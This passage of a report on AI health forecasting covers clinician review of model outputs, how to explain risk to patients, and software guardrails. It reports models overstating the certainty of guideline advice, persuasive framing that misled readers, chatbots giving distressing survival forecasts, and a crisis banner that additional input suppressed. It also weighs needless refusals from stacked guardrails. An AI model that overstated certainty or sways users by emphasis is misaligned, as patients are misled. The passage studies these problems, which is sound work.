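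These tasks differ from forecasting for a patient at home in ways that favor the model. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. The physician can't phone the patient or listen to her heart, so the task excludes much of what a clinician could add. The Oxford trial showed that models can do much worse when ordinary people have to supply the facts.

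In one respect, a forecast is harder to review than a diagnosis. A doctor who has overlooked a diagnosis can often recognize it once the software names it, but can't tell just from reading "4%" that the figure should be 8%. Doctors also can't reliably check the figure against their own estimates, because unaided judgement often underestimates high risks.

The Antalya study of brain bleeds did test forecasts, but ChatGPT and the specialists worked separately, so it doesn't show whether review by specialists would have made ChatGPT's forecasts better or worse.

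Forecasts do have one advantage, which is that a reviewer can average two of them. Suppose that the doctor's and the model's estimates are equally accurate, each with a mean squared error of σ² around the patient's true risk, and that neither is too high or too low on average. The average of the two has a mean squared error of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the mean squared error. If the doctor reads the model's figure first and drifts toward it, so that ρ is 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 5%. A doctor should therefore write down an estimate before seeing the model's, as the physicians in the CORA study did with their answers. A shared gap in the record would still cause related errors, since neither the doctor nor the model would know about Ruth's arm.

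### Approving drafted messages

Patients are more likely to encounter clinician review as a message that software drafted and a doctor approved. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch rollout as they sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft for 58% of the messages. They kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or only about a quarter of all messages.

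One exchange in the study shows why clinicians rewrite so much. A patient recovering from norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample, and the draft reply was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, and changed this to four weeks.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, saw the same kind of change when nine eye specialists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. The model's drafts were generally accurate, with occasional errors, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and the patient's expectations. But the specialists showed some automation bias. They could tell the model what to change instead of rewriting the text themselves, which took less effort but introduced new errors.

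Clinicians seem to avoid the worst drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't use. The researchers had expected clinicians to avoid drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler errors of reasoning. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because a busy clinician has to think beyond the patient's question to notice what the reply leaves out.

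Review works better when the reviewer can compare the draft with a source. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer of a note can check it against what the doctor and patient said, whereas a forecast has no such source.

None of these message studies planted errors, so they can't show what share of errors clinicians would catch. They do show that careful review takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The analysis concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI draft than writing the reply themselves. This tempts doctors to edit less, and *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) warns that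 doing so could send low-quality content to patients.

### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE is a Google research system that holds diagnostic conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), that questions the patient but leaves medical advice to a physician.

g-AMIE first takes a general history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks targeted questions to tell them apart, before summarizing the conversation and letting the patient correct it. A second program checks every reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. g-AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message, which a primary care physician reads alongside the full transcript. The physician can edit both before approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

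This design has two advantages for someone like Ruth. The targeted questions could prompt her to mention the arm pain, and she would not see a number until a physician had approved it.

The study compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians in 60 simulated consultations with actors. One group was early-career physicians, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history and propose a diagnosis and treatment plan without giving the patient advice. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than the clinicians, and the final decisions after physician review were better too. Review also took less time than full consultations had in earlier work.

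The clinicians had to work in an unfamiliar way, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates their performance. The study also doesn't measure separately how many of g-AMIE's mistakes the reviewing physicians caught. In one of its examples, the draft note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, which the expected standard included.

The delay is a more basic problem for urgent forecasts. The physician reviews the case some time after the conversation, which is fine for a ten-year forecast. But Ruth can't wait until morning for a physician to review her chest pressure, so a system like this would also need an immediate route to emergency care.

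### Handing a case to a clinician

g-AMIE passes every case to a physician. A more autonomous system would pass on only the difficult ones, an arrangement that Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call "human-on-the-loop" oversight. They compare the clinician to a school principal who doesn't learn of a problem until a student turns up at the office. The software has to recognize its own limits, which they say current AI does badly. ChatGPT's uninformative confidence ratings in the Antalya study support them.

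Even when the right case reaches the clinician, the summary can contain too little or too much information. Goodman and Morgan ask whether software should list every possible diagnosis or only the most likely ones. A short list may leave out a dangerous condition, while a long one may make the important detail hard to find or prompt needless tests. They call for trials to settle such questions.

One trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, has looked at what doctors do with these summaries. Patients used the chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had its help. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but the same result could occur if doctors had largely ignored them.

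### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, AI checks the clinicians' work rather than the reverse. The clinical officers train for three years and often work without a senior doctor nearby. They make the decisions, and a tool called AI Consult checks their notes and warns them about possible mistakes. Njeri used this tool when she found the infant's heart defect.

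*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had an AI decision support tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the officer had the tool. However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool, compared with 2.0% of the other patients.

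After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favored the tool, with an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have made no difference. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Only about 20 per 1,000 had a treatment failure, which left little room for a large benefit. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

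An expert panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers' main problem here was therefore ignoring good advice rather than accepting bad advice. Doctors could likewise ignore a good forecast that conflicts with their first impression.

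The trial tested diagnosis and treatment. Its closest measure to forecasting was whether officers classified patients as at risk of diabetes. Officers with the tool did so for 50% of the relevant patients, compared with 54% for officers without it. In both groups, only about one in 20 of those at risk had a diabetes test, and a forecast does little good without follow-up, whether or not a clinician reviews it.

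### When review is worth its cost

If each of the 10,000 forecasts in the earlier example took two minutes to review, reviewers would spend 333 hours removing a net 110 errors, or about three hours per error. If software could pick out 2,000 doubtful forecasts that included 400 of the 500 wrong ones, the same reviewers would correct 240 errors and add 32. This would leave 292 wrong forecasts instead of 390 and take only 67 hours.

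The saving depends on choosing the right 2,000. The software's stated confidence is a poor guide, but other signs can help, such as whether a forecast lies close to the patient's threshold. Devanand and colleagues base the level of oversight on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it. By that standard, a forecast that might keep Ruth at home tonight needs review more urgently than a forecast of her ten-year risk.

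Two minutes may also be too little time. If the reviewer only rereads the record that the model used, review adds the doctor's judgement but no new facts. A phone call might take ten minutes, but it could reveal the arm pain that makes 4% the wrong number. The doctor also needs to be able to change the forecast or withhold it, as g-AMIE's reviewers could when they asked for a follow-up consultation. A doctor who can only approve messages, and has a hundred more waiting, is unlikely to phone the patient.

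## How should uncertainty be explained to a patient?

Suppose Ruth has now mentioned the ache in her arm, and the chatbot replies, "Your risk is 8%." The figure matches the earlier example, in which 20 of 250 people who stayed at home with chest pressure that spread to the arm had a heart attack within two days. But the reply leaves out the event, the time span and how far Ruth should trust the number.

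### Three kinds of doubt

Even if 8% is exactly right, nobody knows whether Ruth will be one of the 8 in 100 people who have a heart attack or one of the 92 who don't. A single percentage expresses only this kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome.

The probability itself is also uncertain. Another 250 people with the same symptoms might have had 14 or 27 heart attacks. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far the true rate could lie from the estimate, and its width depends heavily on the amount of data.

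| Data behind the forecast | Forecast | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heart attacks among 25 people | 8% | 2% to 25% |
| 20 heart attacks among 250 people | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| 80 heart attacks among 1,000 people | 8% | 6% to 10% |

Ruth would read "8%" in all three cases. Her threshold for going to the hospital is 4.8%. With 250 people, the whole interval lies above that threshold, but with 25 people, the interval includes risks at which she would be better off at home.

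Finally, the model may not apply to Ruth. Perhaps most of the 250 people were men, or few of them smoked. More data from the same kind of people would narrow the interval without reducing this doubt.

These two hidden doubts don't always change what Ruth should do tonight. Suppose half the people with her symptoms have a risk of 2% and the other half 14%, and nobody can tell which group she is in. Her risk is still 8%, and going to the hospital still has an expected net benefit of 0.68, where one unit is a wasted evening. But if one more question could tell the groups apart, the low-risk group could stay at home and the high-risk group would gain 0.14 × 20 − 0.86 = 1.94 each by going, or 0.97 averaged over everyone. The answer is therefore worth about 0.29 of an evening to her, far more than the few seconds it takes to give. A wide range is useful mainly as a sign that it may be worth finding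 out more before deciding.

### Words or numbers?

Research on drug leaflets suggests that words convey the size of a risk badly, which could be a problem if a chatbot tells Ruth that a heart attack is "unlikely" instead of giving her the number. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials in which people read about a drug's side effects, with the risks given either as numbers or in terms from European Commission guidelines. In those guidelines, "common" means a risk of 1% to 10% and "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%. On average, people who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number, and people who read "rare" estimated it about 10 points higher. People who read the numbers were also more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the drug.

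Numbers didn't fully solve the problem, as only 9% to 50% of the people who read one gave the correct probability afterwards in the trials that reported this. Nearly all the participants imagined needing the drug, and two British research groups ran all ten trials. The trials also didn't test "unlikely" or any forecast of a disease. Ruth's 8% would count as "common" on the European scale, which might frighten her, whereas "unlikely" might reassure her too much. She couldn't compare either word with her threshold.

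### Is "8 in 100" better than "8%"?

The choice between percentages and frequencies matters less than people might expect. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how well people find, remember and calculate with health probabilities, and found conflicting evidence on the two formats. A highly credible study found that people picked percentages out of a table more easily than rates per 1,000, while two less credible studies disagreed with each other.

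The other half of the review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), looked at how large a risk seems. It found strong evidence that "8%" and "8 in 100" seem about equally large, although *From numerical to empathy* reports that small risks seemed larger when written as percentages. Risks should not be written as "1 in" some number, such as "1 in 12", because in 16 of 22 findings people thought a risk was larger, or worried about it more, in that format.

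Some writers add to the confusion by using "natural frequencies" for any statement like "8 in 100". Ancker and colleagues reserve the term for a set of counts from one group of people that lets a reader work out a further probability. Few people could calculate the chance of an event after an alarm from the 1% base rate and the error rates of the alarm program described earlier. In natural frequencies, 80 of the 1,070 people who got an alarm had an event, or about 7 in 100.

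*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomized crossover trial of this kind of problem, in which 329 medical and psychology students were asked to calculate the chance that a person with a positive test really had the disease. With natural frequencies, 36.2% got it right, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. The trial didn't include percentages. Because almost two-thirds of the students got it wrong even with natural frequencies, a chatbot that has these counts should do the calculation for Ruth and give her the result.

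Ancker and colleagues found that people remember whole numbers better than decimals, so "8%" is better than "8.37%", which also suggests a precision that no forecast from 250 people has. People remember a risk shown as a grid of symbols better if the symbols are human figures rather than blocks. For long-term forecasts, some calculators give a "heart age". In one study, people remembered this better than a percentage after two weeks, but weak evidence suggests that it also worries them more. Ruth might remember "your heart is 70" better than "12% in ten years", but the heart age wouldn't tell her how likely a heart attack is.

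### Frames and relative risks

The statements "8 in 100 will have a heart attack" and "92 in 100 will not" give the same fact, but Ancker and colleagues found that such framing strongly affects risky choices. A patient who reads only the second statement may feel safe enough to stay at home. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* includes a checklist for patient decision aids that recommends stating the risk both ways, naming the population and time period, and using the same denominator throughout. The advice rests partly on expert judgement. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of decision aids, came from 14 specialists who chose studies to illustrate their recommendations and did not search the literature systematically.

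Relative risks are even more likely to mislead when given alone. A chatbot could truthfully tell Ruth that arm pain doubles her risk, since it raises the forecast from 4% to 8%. But a rise from 14 to 28 in 100,000 is also a doubling. Büchter and colleagues describe a scare in the UK in 1995, when news reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 14 in 100,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

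Giving patients every format at once may confuse them. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a randomized study that presented the benefit of cancer treatment in four ways. People who saw all four together found the information more confusing than people who saw only one. The paper rates the study as low quality.

### What happens to trust when a forecast includes a range?

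*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* summarizes earlier research as showing that disclosing uncertainty around a number doesn't necessarily reduce trust in the number or its source. A chatbot may therefore be able to admit doubt without losing patients' trust. This conclusion is tentative for a forecast like Ruth's, because Ancker and colleagues found only five results on how showing uncertainty affects trust in a single health probability.

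The wording of a range also affects how people judge the risk. In one study, people who read a band such as "up to 1 in 100" thought the risk was higher than did people who read a single rate inside that band. Another found that people identified the risk more accurately from a single rate than from "up to a 1 in 10 chance". So "about 8 in 100, and probably between 5 and 12" is a safer choice than "up to 12 in 100".

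### How models overstate certainty

A model can explain uncertainty well only if its wording reflects that uncertainty, and current models often fail at this. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested advice on managing patients' care, not forecasts. They wrote a short case for each of 59 statements from four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, and asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management. Three specialists then judged whether the content of each answer agreed with the guideline, and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the evidence behind it.

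| | Content agreed with guideline | Wording matched the strength and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 statements | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong recommendations | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendations | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| All 59, after a prompt asking for calibrated wording | 96.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.2 was as accurate on weak recommendations as on strong ones, but it worded most of the weak ones too firmly. Guideline panels make a recommendation weak when the evidence is thin or when the right choice depends on what the patient values. A patient who reads "you should have the procedure" may not realize that she has a choice.

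The improvement in the last row suggests that the model could word its advice more carefully when instructed, but didn't by default. That is encouraging for developers, who could put the instruction into their product, because most patients wouldn't know to write it. The test was small, though, with only 15 weak recommendations and one answer to each prompt, and the specialists knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the wording.

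A chatbot's confident tone could be particularly harmful to people who can't check the facts. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, cites emerging evidence that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Asking the chatbot how sure it is helps little, since the confidence ratings in the Antalya and Mount Sinai studies were uninformative.

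### Can wording alone change a decision?

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can mislead people by how it presents correct facts. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered a few sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change the answer.

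The analyses helped overall, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But in 2.81% of cases, averaged across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one. One participant had correctly judged that earwax needed no treatment in a patient who could hear well, but switched after reading an analysis that emphasized that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

That participant may have reacted to the emphasis, but the human experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because the analyses also supplied facts and sometimes wrong answers. People who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% when it was right.

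Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which every model wrote up the same facts. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to simulate two readers of each text, one following the rules of probability and one with human biases. The two readers disagreed on 14.6% of the questions when a small Llama model wrote the text, but on only 1.1% when GPT-5.1 did. With text from the larger models, the two readers did not differ significantly in accuracy. This result is reassuring about strong models, but simulated readers are weak evidence of how frightened patients would respond, and the framing studies already show that equivalent statements can lead people to different choices.

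### Do people heed disclaimers?

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) collected 908 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to 227 real patient questions. The models advised consulting a professional in 97% of the answers, and did so more firmly when the question was more urgent. But about a third of the questions described symptoms that a person could treat at home or have checked later. If nearly every answer tells Ruth to see a doctor, she can't tell from that advice alone whether her symptoms tonight are urgent.

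Disclaimers are also a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were hardly more common in the cases where more of its answers were potentially harmful.

How often disclaimers appear depends on the product and the task. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on back pain, they appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, older models included one in 60% to 97% of their answers about hip X-rays. A patient therefore can't take a missing disclaimer as a sign that the answer is safe.

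In 2020, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary tested whether users act on a disclaimer, using 32 adults and simulated voice assistants (*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, 2021). Each participant read out four questions about medicines. The assistant repeated each question, either correctly or in garbled form, and then gave advice that could cause harm. Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was no alternative to a doctor's advice.

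Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 trials (42%). They chose to contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without one. The disclaimer had an effect, but participants still didn't choose to contact a professional in 70% of the trials that included it. Some participants thought the disclaimer was meant to protect the company, and some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time.

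The garbled questions come closer to a hedged answer, because they gave people a reason to doubt that particular reply. Participants followed the advice in 21 of the 64 trials with a garbled question and 33 of the 64 with a correct one. This suggests that a specific doubt, such as "this estimate assumes the pain doesn't spread", might work better than a standard notice. One drawback is that a correct repetition made people more willing to follow advice that was just as harmful.

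The experiment was small, and its participants mostly had good health literacy and were reading from a script. A modern chatbot that writes "I'm not certain, but this is probably muscle strain" may affect people differently. The hedge could make them cautious, or make the chatbot seem honest and its guess more believable.

### Rewriting "your risk is 8%"

Suppose the chatbot has a reliable forecast from the 250 people and knows that most of them were men. Ruth could receive this message:

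> Call an ambulance now. Chest pressure that spreads to the arm can be a sign of a heart attack. Do not drive yourself. If 100 people with these symptoms stayed at home, about 8 would have a heart attack in the next two days and about 92 would not. The true number of heart attacks is probably between 5 and 12. This estimate comes from 250 people whose chest pressure spread to the arm. Most were men, so it may be less accurate for you. It does not include a heart tracing, a blood test or your blood pressure today. Those results could make the estimate much higher or lower, and the hospital can get them quickly.

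The instruction comes first because Ruth needs it more urgently than the number and may stop reading. The phrase "stayed at home" makes clear that 8 in 100 is the risk without treatment, which is the figure she needs for her decision. The range shows how uncertain the probability is, and the remark about men shows why it may not apply to her. The list of missing results explains why the hospital can give a better answer than the chatbot.

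An explanation of her ten-year forecast of 12% would need the same parts with different content. The first paragraph could suggest an appointment in the next few weeks, and the last could say that stopping smoking and treating her blood pressure would lower the figure.

The message is several times longer than the original, and developers would need to test how much of it patients take in. A shorter version could give the instruction and the two frequencies first, then show the rest if the patient taps for more.

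A chatbot can write this message honestly only if the 250 people exist. If the language model made up the "8%" itself, there may be no study behind the figure and no way to calculate the range. The model could make up a study and a range too, and the result would look more trustworthy than the percentage alone. The chatbot should leave out a number produced this way (an example of abstention) and keep the first paragraph.

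### Months to live

Forecasts of death carry an extra risk because some patients don't want to hear them. Michael Foote, a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, told NBC News that patients had come to him in tears after a chatbot gave them six to twelve months to live. He called the forecasts "totally ridiculous", according to HealthDay (2026). HealthDay doesn't report how many patients this happened to, which chatbot they used or what they had typed, so we can't tell from this account how common such forecasts are.

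Even an accurate survival figure is easy to misread. Suppose a cancer has a median survival of nine months, meaning that half the patients live longer than that, and the risk of dying stays the same from month to month. Of 100 patients, about 37 would die within six months, 23 between six and twelve months, and 40 after more than a year, including 16 who would live for more than two years. A chatbot that restated the median as "six to twelve months to live" would be wrong for 77 of the 100.

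*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a study in which 26 people interpreted several kinds of survival information. Only 8 understood median survival, and many seem to have mistaken it for the average, which would be 13 months in the example above. Sixteen understood absolute survival, the share of patients still alive at a given time. For a patient who wants to know, "About 40 in 100 people are alive after a year" is therefore a better starting point than a number of months.

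A patient's wish not to know her prognosis deserves respect because she cannot unread it. A patient who asks what a scan result means may not want an estimate of how long she will live. The risk of telling her more than she wants to know is greater now that chatbots can draw on connected records in any conversation, since a question about a sore back could bring up a cancer she had chosen not to discuss. A doctor can find out what she already understands, offer to say more, and stop when she has heard enough.

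Withholding a forecast can also do harm. A patient may need a realistic one to arrange care for her children or decide whether to accept another round of chemotherapy. It is best to ask her first whether she wants numbers, a general description such as "months rather than years", or no forecast for now, and to let her change her mind later.

If a chatbot asks "Do you want to know your life expectancy?" only when the forecast is bad, users can infer the forecast from the question. It would be better to ask every user when they connect their records, before the software has calculated anything, and to apply the answer to automatic reminders as well as conversations. Someone who declines would still need urgent instructions, so the chatbot should tell Ruth to call an ambulance if she needs one, even if she has refused to see any percentage.

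The chatbot should ask the patient whether to share a forecast, but the patient may not be the person typing. A daughter who uploads her father's records might want a forecast that he has told his doctors to keep from him. If he can decide for himself, the chatbot should get his permission before showing her the forecast. If he can't, whoever has legal authority to make his medical decisions should choose, guided by what he would have wanted. A consumer chatbot often won't know whose record it has received, so it should ask before giving any forecast of death.

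## Which safeguards can be built into the software?

A few months after she had chest pressure, Ruth has a fever and a bad cough. She asks the chatbot how likely the infection is to become life-threatening in the next three days. No clinician will read the answer first, so any protection has to come from the software. At several points between her question and the reply, developers can add guardrails, which are rules or mechanisms that limit what the software may output or do.

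One guardrail is rarely enough. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026), an unreviewed survey, applies the Swiss cheese model from patient safety research, in which every layer of defense has holes and harm gets through where the holes line up. Suppose three guardrails each miss 30% of dangerous answers. If their misses are independent, 0.3³, or 2.7%, get through. If all three depend on the same fact that Ruth left out, as many as 30% could. Adding guardrails also increases needless refusals. If each one independently blocks 5% of harmless answers, the three together block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

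### Emergency rules

The software should first check for signs that require an ambulance whatever the forecast, such as blue lips or being too breathless to speak. This emergency rule is ordinary code that shows the same instruction every time it recognizes a listed sign. By contrast, GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people with the same brain bleed in the Oxford trial. Ruth's first message contains none of the listed signs, but the rule should run again on everything she types later.

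The main weakness of safeguards triggered by warning signs is that they can miss those signs. "My lips are a funny color" may not match "blue lips", and a patient may not mention the sign at all. Adding lab results to one suicidal patient's message stopped ChatGPT Health's crisis banner from appearing. Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, recommend red-teaming these triggers, where testers look for messages that should set them off but don't.

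They also call for a careful balance between recall, the share of emergencies a rule catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The 1,000 people with chest pressure from the earlier example show the trade-off:

| Rule for calling an ambulance | People sent | Heart attacks caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pressure that spreads to the arm | 250 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 8% |
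| Any chest pressure | 1,000 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 4% |

The wider rule catches 20 more heart attacks but sends 730 more people for care needlessly. It is better only for users who value early treatment of one heart attack at more than 36.5 wasted evenings. Ruth valued it at 20, so the wider rule is worse for her. A fixed rule imposes one decision threshold on every user, however they weigh these outcomes.

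### Limits on which events the software may forecast

The next check is whether the software should forecast this event. A developer could allow forecasts only for events with a clear definition, a stated time span and a model that researchers have tested on people like the user. Ruth's ten-year heart risk would qualify, because SCORE2 is such a model. "Life-threatening in three days" would not qualify as she phrased it, but the software could offer the nearest tested measure instead.

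*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar limit for all health questions. Platforms would treat these questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. For forecasts, this would mean using calculators that such societies endorse.

Patients can get around a limit on forecasts without meaning to. A patient who can't get a percentage may ask whether she should worry, and "you'll probably be fine" is a forecast without a number, so the limit has to apply to replies as well as questions. The limit also shuts out people with rare diseases, because there may be no tested model for them, and they may have few other places to ask.

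Chatbots have tended to refuse too rarely. In the *BMJ Open* study, five chatbots refused only two of 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. The questions were about general health and did not ask for forecasts. The study also used older, free versions of the chatbots (Machine Learning for Science, 2026), so current products may refuse more often.

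### Asking for what is missing

Suppose the software uses qSOFA, a score that doctors use to find patients with an infection who are at higher risk of dying. It counts three signs: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) of 100 or lower, and confusion. The score is positive if the patient has two or more. Ruth counts 24 breaths a minute and seems to be thinking clearly, but she hasn't mentioned her blood pressure.

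Ruth has one sign present, one absent and one unknown, so her score is either 1 or 2. A program that treated the missing blood pressure reading as normal would report 1, a negative score. The software should ask her for the reading instead. She can take it herself because she keeps a cuff at home for her high blood pressure. A reading of 96 would make the score positive, and 128 would make it negative.

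Some gaps don't matter:

| Signs present | Signs absent | Unknown | Possible scores | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 or 3 | Report a positive score |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Ask |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Report a negative score |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | Ask about one, and about the other only if the first is present |

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this method on six medical calculators. HEART, CURB-65 and qSOFA forecast outcomes for patients with chest pain, pneumonia and infection, respectively. PERC and Wells help diagnose a clot that is already blocking an artery in the lung, and Cockcroft-Gault estimates kidney function.

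In this design, a language model reads the patient's note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code then resets an input to unknown if its quotation doesn't appear in the note, and works out the lowest and highest scores still possible. If both fall in the same risk category, the code reports that category. Otherwise it displays a question whose answer could change the category, updates the range and repeats the check.

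Vera Zúñiga generated 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each calculator, and left out each input with 30% probability. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read them, and a simulated clinician answered the questions. For comparison, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 handled the same cases and decided for itself what to ask.

| Approach | Right category | Questions per case | Answered too early | Under-triaged |
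|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 40.0% | 8.5% |

Under-triage here means assigning a patient to a lower-risk category than the calculator gives when it has every input. Treating missing findings as normal under-triaged 8.5% of the patients (95% confidence interval 7.1% to 10.2%). This approach answered too early in 40% of the cases, and about a fifth of those early answers were falsely reassuring. Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half of the notes left the category open, so the 8.5% is not an estimate for real clinics.

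In a harder test, the simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly. Treating missing findings as normal then had the highest accuracy, 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for asking only what could change the category. It scored higher because the study counted every abstention as an error, and a program that asks few questions rarely has to abstain. But treating missing findings as normal under-triaged 8.4% of the patients, compared with 0.3% for asking only what could change the category, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the more dangerous program.

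When nobody could supply the deciding fact, the safer method assumed the highest-risk category still possible, and with the unreliable clinician it placed about 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category.

The study can't show whether patients would be better off, because its cases are synthetic and the correct categories came from the calculator rather than from patient outcomes. Real notes also leave out more information. Vera Zúñiga applied the method to 584 published case reports, and only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. For the HEART score, the figure was 13%.

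Patients at home know even less than those notes contain. The HEART score gives up to two points for each of five items, including a heart tracing and troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Without those two results, a patient's score could be any of five consecutive numbers, and no HEART risk category covers more than four scores. The chatbot therefore cannot determine the category from questions alone and has to send the patient for tests.

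The method also detects missing information only for items on its own list. If Ruth takes a drug that weakens her immune system, the software would never prompt her to report it, because qSOFA does not include it. Someone with a high fever may also not notice her own confusion.

### When the software should decline to answer

Sometimes no further question can resolve the uncertainty, and the software should then decline to give a forecast. The Antalya and Mount Sinai studies showed that a model's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to decline. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors instead.

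Suppose a developer has a model that forecasts a dangerous event, and records from 999 past patients that were not used to train it. Each patient's error score is 1 − *p* if the event happened and *p* if it did not, where *p* is the forecast probability of the event. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and the 900th is 0.6. For a new patient, the software keeps every outcome that would give an error score of 0.6 or less.

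| Forecast | Outcomes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | No event | Answer |
| 50% | Event, no event | Abstain |
| 75% | Event | Answer |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, her error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the software has kept the true outcome. This holds however accurate the model is. *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the same rule for asthma forecasts and counts a result that keeps both outcomes as an abstention.

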